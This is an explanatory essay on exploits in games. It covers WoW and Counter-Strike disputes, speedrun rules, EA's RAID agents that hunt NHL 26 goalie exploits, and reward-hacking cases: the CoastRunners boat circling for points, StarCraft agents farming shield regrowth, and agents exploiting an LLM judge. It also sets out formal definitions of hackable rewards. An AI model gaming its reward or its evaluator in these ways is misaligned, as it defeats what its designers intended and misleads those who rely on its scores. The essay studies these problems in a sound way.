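Otherwise, he objects to an unplanned tactic if it makes a fight trivial, or if it makes the fight both easier and less fun. In one fight, three mages took turns freezing every new enemy until more than fifty stood in a frozen clump, and most of the other players had little to do. Blizzard wanted to stop this but waited for a scheduled update, because an immediate fix would have made the spell's on-screen description wrong for hundreds of thousands of players to solve a problem that affected a few hundred.

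Ensidia's bombs made the Val'kyr trivial, so Blizzard had good reason to repair the platform. But the guild is much harder to judge than the players who attacked Gara'jal through his gate. Those players had to drag the boss onto the gate and walk out of the room, which nobody does by accident. A rogue who throws a bomb for a little extra damage, however, does exactly the same thing as one who throws it to rebuild the floor. Mein-MMO's *Once the guild Ensidia was banned, now they are honored in WoW* reports that Blizzard joked about the bombs years later in an in-game achievement.

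### Speedrunning and the trouble with "glitchless"

Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, avoid many of these disputes by keeping separate records for different sets of rules. A category called Any% usually requires only that the player reach the ending, while 100% requires completing everything the game offers. Other categories ban all glitches, or just one. In *Final Fantasy VI*, a bug in a command called Sketch can scramble the game's memory, and runners have used it to skip large parts of the story. Such a run is allowed in Any% but not in "Any% No Sketch Glitch". The two rulings don't conflict, and players who enjoy breaking the game and players who would rather play through it can both compete for records.

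A category that bans all glitches needs someone to decide what counts as one. Defining a glitch as anything the developers did not intend is hard to apply, because runners often can't find out what the developers intended, and sometimes the developers disagreed, as id's did over strafe jumping. That definition would also ban things nobody minds, such as characters clipping slightly into walls, which happens all the time, or small bugs that a runner can trigger without noticing. The volunteers who check submitted videos need a definition they can apply from what they see on the screen.

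Tournament organisers have had the same trouble with pixel walking. According to FACEIT's *What is pixel walking and what are the consequences of doing so?*, the ESEA League defines it as taking a position on an invisible ledge that is "not within the design of the map". Applying this definition requires knowing the design. A fan checked the Overpass boost by opening the map in Hammer, Valve's editing program, and found no ledge there. VaKarM jokes about organisers having to do this for every boost.

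Speedrunners therefore usually define "glitchless" with a list of banned tricks, sometimes adding a second list of questionable tricks that are allowed. The lists can look arbitrary, since the community may ban one use of a bug and allow another that is too minor or too common to be worth banning. But everyone in the category follows the same rules and can read them before starting.

A list can't cover a trick that nobody has discovered yet. Speedrunners can live with this, because the video of a run is still there and the community can argue about it for weeks, then add the trick to the list or open a new category. DreamHack's administrators had one night and could send only one team to the semi-final. For this reason, VaKarM thinks tournament rules should not try to list every forbidden action. It prefers the rule at another tournament, EMS Cologne, where players could stand on teammates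 except to see over a wall or ceiling meant to block their view. Applying that rule also requires knowing what the map's designers intended, but it is usually easier to tell that a wall should block the view than whether a few pixels of ledge are deliberate.

### What players object to

For *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six players for 30 to 60 minutes each about bugs and the people who exploit them. She showed them one clip of a bug and another of a feature that looks like a bug. She also took notes on half an hour of each of two recordings by the same streamer. She sorted the material first by topic, then by whether the speaker regarded the bug as good or bad.

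Her interviewees objected to exploits mainly when other players suffered from them. One was happy with exploits, "but the moment it starts to impact the other person's game", they stopped being fun. Even interviewees who did not speedrun had no such objection to speedruns. Players could also enjoy bugs they came across by accident, particularly with friends. In one recording, players mounted a gun turret on a truck, which the game should not have allowed. The truck sank into the ground and one of them died, and the streamer said he had not laughed so hard in a long time. The same bug became annoying if it kept happening, and interviewees who played alone for the story disliked anything that interrupted their immersion.

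The players disagreed about who should deal with exploits. Some held developers entirely responsible, one because players had paid for the game, while others thought a good player should report what he found. They also had mixed feelings about fixes, and one complained that the developers of a Spider-Man game had made it duller by removing a bug. Backus concludes that players care less about the type of bug than about how often it happens, in what context and with what result.

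Backus acknowledges that her study is very small. All six interviewees were graduate students in one university department, whom she knew or reached through people she knew, and she belonged to the online community she was observing. The study can't show how common these opinions are. But the central one, that cheating requires a victim, agrees with earlier and larger work by the scholar Mia Consalvo, which Backus cites.

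That opinion doesn't quite explain why speedrunning is acceptable, since a runner who uses a new glitch may also take a rival's record. The rival is protected, though, because he can learn the same glitch and try again tomorrow under the same rules. But LDLC first saw the boost when they were a few rounds from winning, and they were attacking, so they could not have used it from the defenders' starting point even if they had worked out how.

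### Three philosophies of sport

Philosophers of sport have argued for decades about what makes a move part of a game, and the three main positions lead to different rulings on Overpass.

Formalism holds that the rules define the game. Its usual representative is Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) describes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but the rules forbid this, and golf would not exist if players did not accept the harder way. It seems to follow that anyone who breaks the rules has stopped playing the game, and so can't win it.

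DreamHack's final ruling is close to what a formalist would recommend. On this view, if both teams broke the rule on transparent textures, neither had played a proper game of *Counter-Strike* on Overpass, so they had to start again regardless of how much each side gained. The main objection is that formalism depends entirely on the written rules. If the organisers had deleted the clause on textures along with the one on pixel walking, a formalist would have had no reason to take the win away from Fnatic, though the boost would have spoiled the match just as much. Strict formalism is also hard to reconcile with ordinary sport, where people commit fouls constantly and nobody thinks the game has stopped.

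In *The Ethos of Games* (1981), Fred D'Agostino pointed out that basketball's rules forbid a good deal of physical contact that players expect and referees ignore. He called the shared conventions by which people apply a game's rules its ethos, and argued that the game consists of both the rules and the ethos. On this view, an unwritten rule can be as much a part of the game as a written one. Tampere University's *Manners maketh player* describes "gentleman's agreements" among *Counter-Strike* professionals not to use certain bugs. Because these agreements aren't in the tournament rules, organisers can do nothing when someone breaks one, but D'Agostino could say that the player had violated the game as people play it.

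Standing on a teammate's head was clearly acceptable within the ethos of *Counter-Strike*. Some doubtful footholds seem to have been acceptable too, since VaKarM warns that a strict ban on the method would outlaw many common positions. The Overpass boost was harder to judge because hardly anyone outside Fnatic had seen it, so no practice could have formed around it. The anger that followed was the closest thing to a community verdict, and it did more than the administrators did to end Fnatic's tournament.

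That anger also illustrates the main objection to the ethos view, which is that a community's judgments may be unfair. Two Fnatic players were already suspected of cheating, though nothing had been proven against either, and Rock Paper Shotgun noticed "a whiff of mob rule" in the response. Communities also don't always agree, so there may be no accepted practice to consult. For *BM'ing, throwing, bug exploiting, and other forms of (un)sportsmanlike behavior in CS:GO*, Irwin and Naweed (2019) spent 50 hours observing the game's spectators online and then interviewed some. They describe people defending, disputing and changing the limits of acceptable play.

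Interpretivism, which Robert Simon defended in a 2000 paper under the name "broad internalism", is the view that rules should be read in the way that best serves the point of the game. Simon drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges settle hard cases with principles that make the best sense of the law as a whole. The philosopher J. S. Russell had found a good example in an 1887 baseball game. A player who had just scored got in the catcher's way so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade baserunners to interfere with fielders, but he had finished his run and was arguably no longer a baserunner. The umpire, Wesley Curry, called the teammate out anyway. Russell thought Curry was right, since otherwise teams could have turned every close play at home plate into a brawl.

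An interpretivist would start from what makes *Counter-Strike* worth playing, and a large part of that is moving through a map without knowing where the opponents are. A sniper who can see almost everything from a place where opponents can barely hit him removes that uncertainty. VaKarM argues much the same, saying that nobody would have complained about a less damaging boost, however the textures behaved. It concludes that organisers should judge a boost by what it achieves rather than by how players got up there. On this reasoning, Fnatic's boost was illegal under any version of the rulebook, while LDLC's might have been harmless. That supports the administrators' first decision, to replay only the second half.

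This is the most convincing of the three accounts of why the boost was wrong, but it gives organisers a lot of discretion. Fnatic could have replied that *Counter-Strike* has always rewarded teams for finding positions their opponents missed, and that two months of secret practice is normal preparation for professionals. Organisers have to choose between these ideas of the game, and a team may not learn which one they hold until after it has won. VaKarM itself wants organisers to publish their rules well in advance, so that nobody trains for a trick that turns out to be illegal.

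Some organisers now openly reserve the right to overrule their own rules. ESL's *IEM Rio 2022 CSGO Game Specific Rules* (2022) warns players that the administrators always have the last word, and that in extreme cases they may go against the rulebook to preserve fair play. A team planning an unusual boost would be wise to ask the administrators first, although its opponents might then hear about it.

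## NHL 26: a game studio trains AI agents to find exploits

Blizzard repaired the Lich King's platform only after a guild had won on it. Studios would rather find such tricks before release, so they pay testers to look for them. At Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the ice hockey series *NHL*, testers spend hours looking for ways to score that the computer-controlled goalie can't handle. They have to start again whenever the developers change the goalie or other parts of the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, July 2026) describes how EA gave part of this search to AI agents.

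### How an agent learns to beat the goalie

The researchers pitted one attacker against one goalie in a development version of *NHL 26*. The game's ordinary AI controlled the goalie, and a reinforcement-learning agent controlled the attacker, who started near the centre line.

The agent had to use a human player's controls, because an exploit that only a machine could perform would be of little use to the testers. It had two control sticks, one for skating and one for moving the hockey stick, and five buttons for dekes, feints that draw a goalie out of position. It could act only once every five frames, and the program smoothed its control-stick movements to prevent superhuman speed.

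The main reward was for goals. An agent that moves at random rarely scores, so the researchers added smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's formula rated as good chances. Training ended when the agent reached a 90% scoring chance or had not improved for 50,000 steps.

They first ran this 20 times from different random starting points. The runs took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours, and all of them ended in one of two patterns. Nine agents took a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, from the left side of the goal, and 11 took a backhand shot from the right. Reinforcement learning is supposed to converge on whatever earns the most reward, so the training was working as it should. But a tester would have to get those two weaknesses fixed before the agents were likely to find a third.

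### Removing the reward for old tricks

The researchers' solution, which they call RAID, is to train a series of agents and stop rewarding each strategy once an agent has found it:

1. Train an agent with the ordinary reward until it stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record its most common type of shot and the average position of the puck when it shoots.
3. Add this record to a list, unless the agent's scoring chance is below 10%.
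4. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for a shot of a listed type within 2 metres of the position listed for it. Then return to step 2.

Both conditions in step 4 have to hold, so if an earlier agent took a snapshot from some spot, a backhand from the same spot still earns the full reward. In one run, agents 12 and 13 shot from almost the same place, but one used a backhand and the other a snapshot, and they skated in from opposite sides. The 2-metre distance came from feedback by the *NHL* development team. A tester who wants fewer, more varied strategies can raise it to 4 metres without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

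On a single PC, a run of 10 rounds took 14 hours and a run of 30 took 48. The first 10 rounds of the longer run all produced strategies above the 10% threshold. Eleven of the remaining 20 failed, and the researchers stopped because only three of the last 11 had succeeded. They showed their first results to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still use these because the researchers were working with an outdated version of the game.

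The six matches are good evidence that the agents find the kind of exploit testers look for. They are weaker evidence about how many exploits the agents miss, since Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many the testers had found in total. They also keep the six exploits secret so that players can't use them.

The average in step 2 can be far from many of an agent's shots. One agent had two favourite spots and chose between them according to where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average, so later agents could still earn rewards for similar shots. If an agent divided its shots evenly between two spots more than 4 metres apart, the average would be more than 2 metres from both, and the rule would exclude neither.

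Agents also learned to score without shooting. The researchers had not expected this, and their program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so these goals were initially missing from the list. For such goals, they now record the puck's last position before it goes in. Fuchs and colleagues take the unexpected goals as a further sign that exploits are hard to define before seeing them. But being unexpected doesn't make these goals exploits, because in real hockey a goal counts even if a player pushes the puck over the line with his stick without anything that looks like a shot.

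### Why the reward can't identify an exploit

RAID lists effective ways to score, but it doesn't separate the exploits from good hockey. Fuchs and colleagues write that this is "not covered by the method", so a person has to watch the strategies and decide which are exploits.

Longer training would not help, because the reward is the same for both. Suppose that a goal earns 1 point and that two strategies each work on 60% of attempts. One is a well-timed deke, and the other exploits a goalie who freezes when the attacker skates in a particular curve. Each earns an average of 0.6 points per attempt. If their success rates differed, training would favour the more successful strategy, regardless of what a designer thought of the frozen goalie.

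The list of old strategies doesn't show which ones are exploits either. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that testers could start a run with known strategies already on the list, so that agents don't rediscover them. These might be good ways of scoring that the designers want to keep, or exploits that the studio hasn't managed to fix, and RAID withholds the reward for both in the same way.

EA's public statements give some idea of how it judges a strategy. EA's *NHL 26 Gameplay Deep Dive* explains that the developers wanted play to reflect the real NHL more consistently. In earlier editions, a quick deke from forehand to backhand, or a pass across the front of the goal, could beat the goalie's AI "too easily", so they changed how goalies read the play. Both are ordinary hockey moves, but the developers objected to how often they worked. An agent's reward reflects a move's success rate but doesn't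 show whether that rate is too high.

EA can even encourage a shot and make it harder to score with, without contradicting itself. Leon Draisaitl, a star forward, often shoots from sharp angles near the goal line, and EA deliberately gave his computer version the same habit. In December 2025, EA's *NHL 26* (2025) update notes listed improved goalie reactions to shots from sharp angles. Nobody could infer either decision from the shot's type and position, which are all that RAID records.

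EA might be able to build a crude automatic test using its tracking data from real NHL arenas, which includes save percentages for different areas of the ice. The test would flag any strategy that succeeds far more often in the game than in real hockey. It would probably flag too many, because RAID's attacker faces no defenders, and an agent that practises one move for hours against the same goalie should do better than real players from almost anywhere.

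Players also disagree about how good the goalies should be. In the EA forum thread *Scoring Consistency Regression After Recent Gameplay Tuning*, a player called hasmatas complained that goalies had become nearly unbeatable when facing the shooter squarely. Another player replied that weak shots still got past them and that he would welcome tougher goalies. EA's community manager agreed that goalies needed to improve, but defended some weak goals because they happen in real hockey too.

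People are also needed after the verdict, to check that a fix has worked. Fuchs and colleagues found that two runs from different starting points produced mostly similar strategies, but each found some that the other missed. A new run may therefore miss an exploit by chance, even if the fix failed. Rerunning the old agent isn't conclusive either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the weakness remains. A tester has to copy the strategy by hand and see whether it still works.

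### Could a program learn the testers' verdicts?

One reply is that a studio could collect testers' verdicts and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new strategies into exploits and good hockey.

The classifier would need many more examples than RAID has provided. The 48-hour run produced 19 usable strategies, and verdicts from earlier editions would become less useful each time EA changed the goalie. The classifier's input would also have to cover the whole play, including the goalie's reaction, and it would need some standard for comparison. It would be least reliable on exploits unlike any in its training data, which are the ones a studio most needs to find.

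A language model might need fewer examples, because its training data includes a great deal about hockey. A studio could describe its standard in words and ask the model to apply it. But the standard still has to come from somewhere. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates this problem with a function that identifies leap years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle can confirm the answer only if some source has supplied the fact that 1900 was not a leap year.

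Recent attempts to automate this judgment have mostly dealt with more obvious faults than a shot that works too well. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called TITAN on two commercial online games. TITAN flags crashes, tasks it can't complete, and actions that take much longer than usual. It detected 82% of the bugs in the test, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, while professional testers detected about 18%. None of its three checks would catch a goalie exploit, because the game runs normally and the shot scores.

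Other faults are visible but depend on context. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, collected 5,238 clips from 120 games and pointed out that a boat flying through the sky may be a fault in one game and normal in another. They built a system that summarises the action in the game and weighs each suspected glitch against innocent explanations. It raised the average score of six open models from 14 to 36 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed glitches and false alarms. The models tested are now badly out of date, so the low scores matter less than the method that improved them.

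Newer agents can still see a failure without recognising it as one. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested agents on web applications rather than games. On one task, the researchers inspected the work of four agents. All four saw the failure, but only two treated it as a bug. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats reaching a state and judging it as separate steps.

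The most successful recent attempt comes from the studio Riot Games. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) planted 48 defects in the quests of an unpublished role-playing game. Thirty-seven broke the game's mechanics or blocked progress, and 11 were design concerns such as misleading directions or spoilers. An agent with no access to the code played each quest with and without its defect and reported anything that seemed wrong. A second model then judged the reports.

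The best two agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 defects. The judge accepted 66 of Astra's 67 reports and left the other undecided. The accepted reports covered 11 defects that nobody had planted. This shows that an agent can recognise many faults from play alone. But the judge had the game's code, a full record of the play and a list of the planted defects. One of the paper's examples of a design concern is an essential item that appears 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. The judge could find the intended figure in the list, but Fuchs and colleagues had no such figure for a backhand from the right side of the goal.

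An agent also has less reason to report a goalie exploit in the hockey experiment than a broken quest, because the exploit helps it earn reward, while a broken quest usually stops it from following its instructions.

Model judges can agree with people fairly well when the criteria are written down. Luo and colleagues cite a test on 200 browser games in which a model's judgments matched human ones 87.9% of the time. The test's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. This correction matters for exploits because they may be rare. If one strategy in ten were an exploit, a program that approved everything would agree with the testers 90% of the time without finding any exploits.

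Luo and colleagues warn that a system trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If a judge's verdict were added to the hockey agents' reward to make them look only for exploits, they might learn legitimate shots that the judge wrongly labelled as exploits, and the testers would have to sort the list again. The survey recommends checking the results with human reviewers and with tests that weren't used in training.

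In EA's football series, developers act on testers' verdicts one case at a time. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2025) describes a goalkeeper trained with a reward based partly on a professional's advice. The developers penalised unnecessary movement because the agent never tires and could otherwise save more shots by moving constantly. After training, testers and professional goalkeepers looked for poor behaviour and exploits. The developers turned each problem into an automatic test with fixed starting positions and handwritten conditions for success, and they could retrain the agent on that situation. EA (2026) reports that the new goalkeeper appeared in *FC 26*.

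The collection grew to 344 tests, and the developers keep the old ones because retraining can undo earlier corrections. In one difficult situation, retraining raised the goalkeeper's success rate from 28% to 78%, but it fell to 69% after two more rounds on other situations. The tests can catch such a decline only in situations that somebody has already judged.

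## AlphaGo's move 37 and the CoastRunners boat: two strategies the rules allowed

EA's hockey agents earned the same reward for a clever deke as for an exploit, so testers had to watch the agents play to tell the two apart. People found it much easier to judge two strategies that AI agents discovered in 2016. Experts soon called AlphaGo's move 37 in the board game Go creative. An agent's way of playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race became the standard example of reward hacking. Nobody had foreseen either strategy, and neither relied on a bug.

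### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth line. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of the program's makers, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator double-checking his screens. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game paused, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's strategy.

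AlphaGo's training had included the convention. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, its makers first trained it on thousands of expert games to teach it how people play, then had it play against versions of itself. One neural network selected moves and another predicted the winner. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37. AlphaGo played it anyway, because its makers had trained it to win and not just to imitate people. It won the game, and the match by 4–1. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw this move, and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

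Lee's only win, in game four, also involved a rare move. Google DeepMind puts the chance of his move 78 at 1 in 10,000 too, and reports that it became known as "God's Touch". Lee had beaten a computer opponent in a way its makers had not prepared it for. EA's testers might describe a shot that the goalie can't handle in roughly the same way. But nobody called Lee's move an exploit. The match was meant to test whether he could beat AlphaGo, while EA's goalie is supposed to make the game feel like hockey.

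Human players took up AlphaGo's ideas. Silver says that people now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable and part of Go knowledge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that a later program, KataGo, would have played the same move after one other exchange. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing only against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own, which top players now study.

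There is also some statistical evidence, but it concerns strong Go programs in general. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined professional players' decisions over seven decades. Scientific American reports that the quality of those decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017. Players also started introducing new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good decisions, on average, than familiar ones. The paper concludes only that the programs "may have improved" human play, and a before-and-after comparison can't support a stronger claim.

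Silver says that move 37 broke every rule Go players are taught. But those rules are advice about how to win, unlike the unwritten rule against stalling forever at tic-tac-toe, which players follow even when breaking it would help them. A player who ignores the advice and loses has played badly, but a win shows that the advice was incomplete. In Google Arts & Culture's account, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says that anyone can play an original move by choosing at random, but that a move is truly creative only if it is also effective.

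### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat race. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an internal test of reinforcement learning on racing games that included CoastRunners. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

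The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit them just as they came back. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never finished the course. Its average score was 20 percent higher than human players', and higher than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

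Later accounts differ on the details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers add to guide an agent towards a goal. According to OpenAI, its researchers ran the game in their Universe software and used its built-in score. The game's makers had placed the targets for people, who would be trying to win the race anyway, but the researchers' agent received no reward other than the points.

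Most of the five questions don't separate the boat from move 37. Both strategies were unforeseen, neither depended on a bug, and neither broke a stated rule. The boat arguably broke an unwritten rule, since human racers take it for granted that they should try to finish. But the more important difference is how well the reward matched the purpose of the game. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, which is the whole aim of a Go match, so any surprising way to earn more reward was also a surprising way to win. The CoastRunners agent was rewarded for its score, a proxy for racing well, so it could find a surprising way to score without getting better at racing.

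A different purpose could reverse both judgments. In a contest for the highest CoastRunners score, players might accept circling the lagoon as the way to win, much as speedrunners accept glitches in Any% runs. If a Go teacher wanted a program that showed beginners ordinary good play, move 37 would be a poor example, and a reward for winning would be only a proxy for teaching.

Nobody can tell from the reward alone whether such a problem exists. Dharna and colleagues point out that with a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. The same score might then have worked well, and the researchers would have had no reason to doubt their assumption.

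### StarCraft agents that let shields recover

Researchers sometimes know exactly what they want and still train on a proxy. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) set up small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each allied unit. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. They included the option of a simple reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default they used a shaped reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning.

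Like EA's hockey agents, untrained StarCraft agents may hardly ever succeed by chance, so they need smaller rewards along the way. AlphaGo did not need them, because one side won every game it played against itself.

Protoss units have shields that grow back after a period without damage. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare Protoss enemies they could have killed, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, each point removed earns 1, and winning earns another 100. Killing the enemy at once earns 150 + 100 = 250. Removing the shields ten times earns 500, even if the agents never win. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the same challenge, notes that regeneration can push the original's total reward above its planned maximum of 20.

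Some shaping rewards avoid this problem. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a result from 1999 by Ng and colleagues. The designer chooses a function φ that gives each state s a value, called its potential, and pays

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

when the agent moves from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and is 1 if they count equally. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best.

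The StarCraft case shows why. Let φ be minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, and let γ be 1. Removing 50 points of shields raises φ by 50 and gives the agents a reward of 50. When the shields grow back, φ falls by 50 and the agents lose that reward, so a full cycle adds nothing to their total. In CoastRunners, a potential equal to the distance covered along the course would likewise add nothing for a full circle, since the boat ends where it began. But this method only preserves whichever policy is best under the main reward. If the main reward is the CoastRunners score, circling remains the best policy.

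### The same inventiveness

Krakovna and colleagues argue that good and bad surprises both come from an algorithm's ability to find ways to obtain reward, and that stronger algorithms find more intricate ones. The result may be a strategy like move 37 if the task description is right, or something like the Lego robot in one of their examples if it is wrong. Researchers wanted that robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down, which put that face on top, instead of stacking it.

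Better algorithms can make a flawed reward more harmful. A weak algorithm might never discover how to hit three targets each time they reappear. It would then produce an ordinary, mediocre racer, and the designers' choice of reward would seem sound. Krakovna and colleagues therefore think researchers have to get better at specifying tasks as agents get better at finding new solutions.

They also argue that the verdict depends on what the researchers are trying to learn. Someone testing an algorithm may only want to know whether it can raise a given score. A loophole is then as good as any other solution, and finding one is a sign of a capable algorithm. By that standard the boat did very well in OpenAI's benchmark, but it raced badly, and anyone who read its score as a measure of racing ability would have ranked it above the human players.

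Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." They are right that nothing in the algorithm makes the distinction, but people can easily tell apart the two examples at the ends of the spectrum because they know what a Go match and a stack of blocks are for. Disagreement is more likely when the purpose is in dispute, as it was over Fnatic's boost. Writing a purpose down completely is also harder than recognising it. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, and they warn that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

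### When one reward rises and another falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition that compares two reward functions. Their word for the agent's rule for choosing actions is a policy. In each state, a policy gives every available action a probability, and training changes those probabilities. If π is a policy, J₁(π) is the total reward it earns on average under the first reward function, and J₂(π) is its total under the second. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

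J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the total for one and lowers the total for the other, and unhackable if no such change exists.

The invented figures below apply this to a boat race. The "wanted" column measures how well each policy races, which the designer cares about but may never have written down.

| Policy | Wanted | Game score | Payment for finishing |
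|---|---|---|---|
| Finish fast | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Finish slowly | 6 | 900 | 1 |
| Circle the lagoon | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |

Switching from a slow finish to a fast one raises the score from 900 to 1,000 and the wanted total from 6 to 10. A designer who compared only these two policies would think the score was a good reward. But switching from a fast finish to circling raises the score to 1,200 and lowers the wanted total to 0, so the two functions are hackable. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the score and the wanted total both rose for a while before the wanted total suddenly collapsed.

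The reward for finishing looks safer. It scores fast and slow finishes the same, but it never ranks a policy above one that is better under the intended reward. The two rewards are therefore unhackable for these three policies.

That changes if the agent can mix policies. Suppose it finishes fast nine times out of ten and circles the rest of the time. It then averages 9 on the intended measure and 0.9 on the proxy, while always finishing slowly earns 6 and 1. Switching from the mixture to the slow finish raises the proxy score and lowers the intended one, so even this sensible proxy is hackable.

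Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always the case. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. Under these conditions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same total reward and so is useless for training.

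The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less if the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy's total reward is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. On a graph of visit counts, total reward therefore rises at a constant rate in a direction set by the reward function. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises total reward under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can freely change its action probabilities can make that change.

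The condition is met by the set of all policies, the set of policies that come close to the highest possible reward, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic, meaning they nearly always choose the same action in a given state. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by assuming that training will produce only good or predictable agents.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all fully deterministic ones. For any intended reward, there is a useful proxy that ranks the policies differently but is still unhackable. Skalse and colleagues originally required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this, showing that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore never enough, because any two points lie on a line. If the boat could only finish fast or circle,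 every reward would rank the two as the designer does, rank them the other way round or treat them as equal, and none of these is a useful simplification. Adding a slow finish makes one possible, because the reward can treat both finishes as equal and still rank them above circling.

Even in a finite set, whether a proxy is safe can depend on small differences in what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that earns 1 point for each room it cleans: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot still earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. The designer therefore has to know how much the kitchen matters before leaving its value out of the reward.

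Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any disagreement between two rewards, including disagreements that training is very unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle earn nothing for solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. "Hackable" means only that a harmful change of policy exists, whether or not training will find it and however little harm it would do.

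### Rewards that work for ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that almost no realistic proxy could pass Skalse and colleagues' test. They think a definition should specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad the result must be to count as hacking. For both, they use a base policy, which is an ordinary way of doing the task, such as the way people do it.

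A proxy is correlated if it tends to be high when the true reward is high, over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

Their traffic example works much like the boat. A few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers, and the designer wanted to reduce total commuting time. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed seemed a good proxy. The trained cars raised it by blocking the ramps onto the highway, which let cars already on the highway move freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times as bad as under the base policy, which imitated human driving.

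The definition also fits the boat if ordinary human play is the base policy. People who follow the course hit targets along the way, so points and progress should be correlated, and a boat that never finishes does worse than most people. But the definition uses the correlation between rewards at each step. If the true reward were given only once, at the finish line, and no target stood there, no step would earn both rewards. The correlation would then be slightly negative, and the score would not count as a proxy. The designer has to express the aim as something like progress per second for the definition to classify the boat's strategy as reward hacking.

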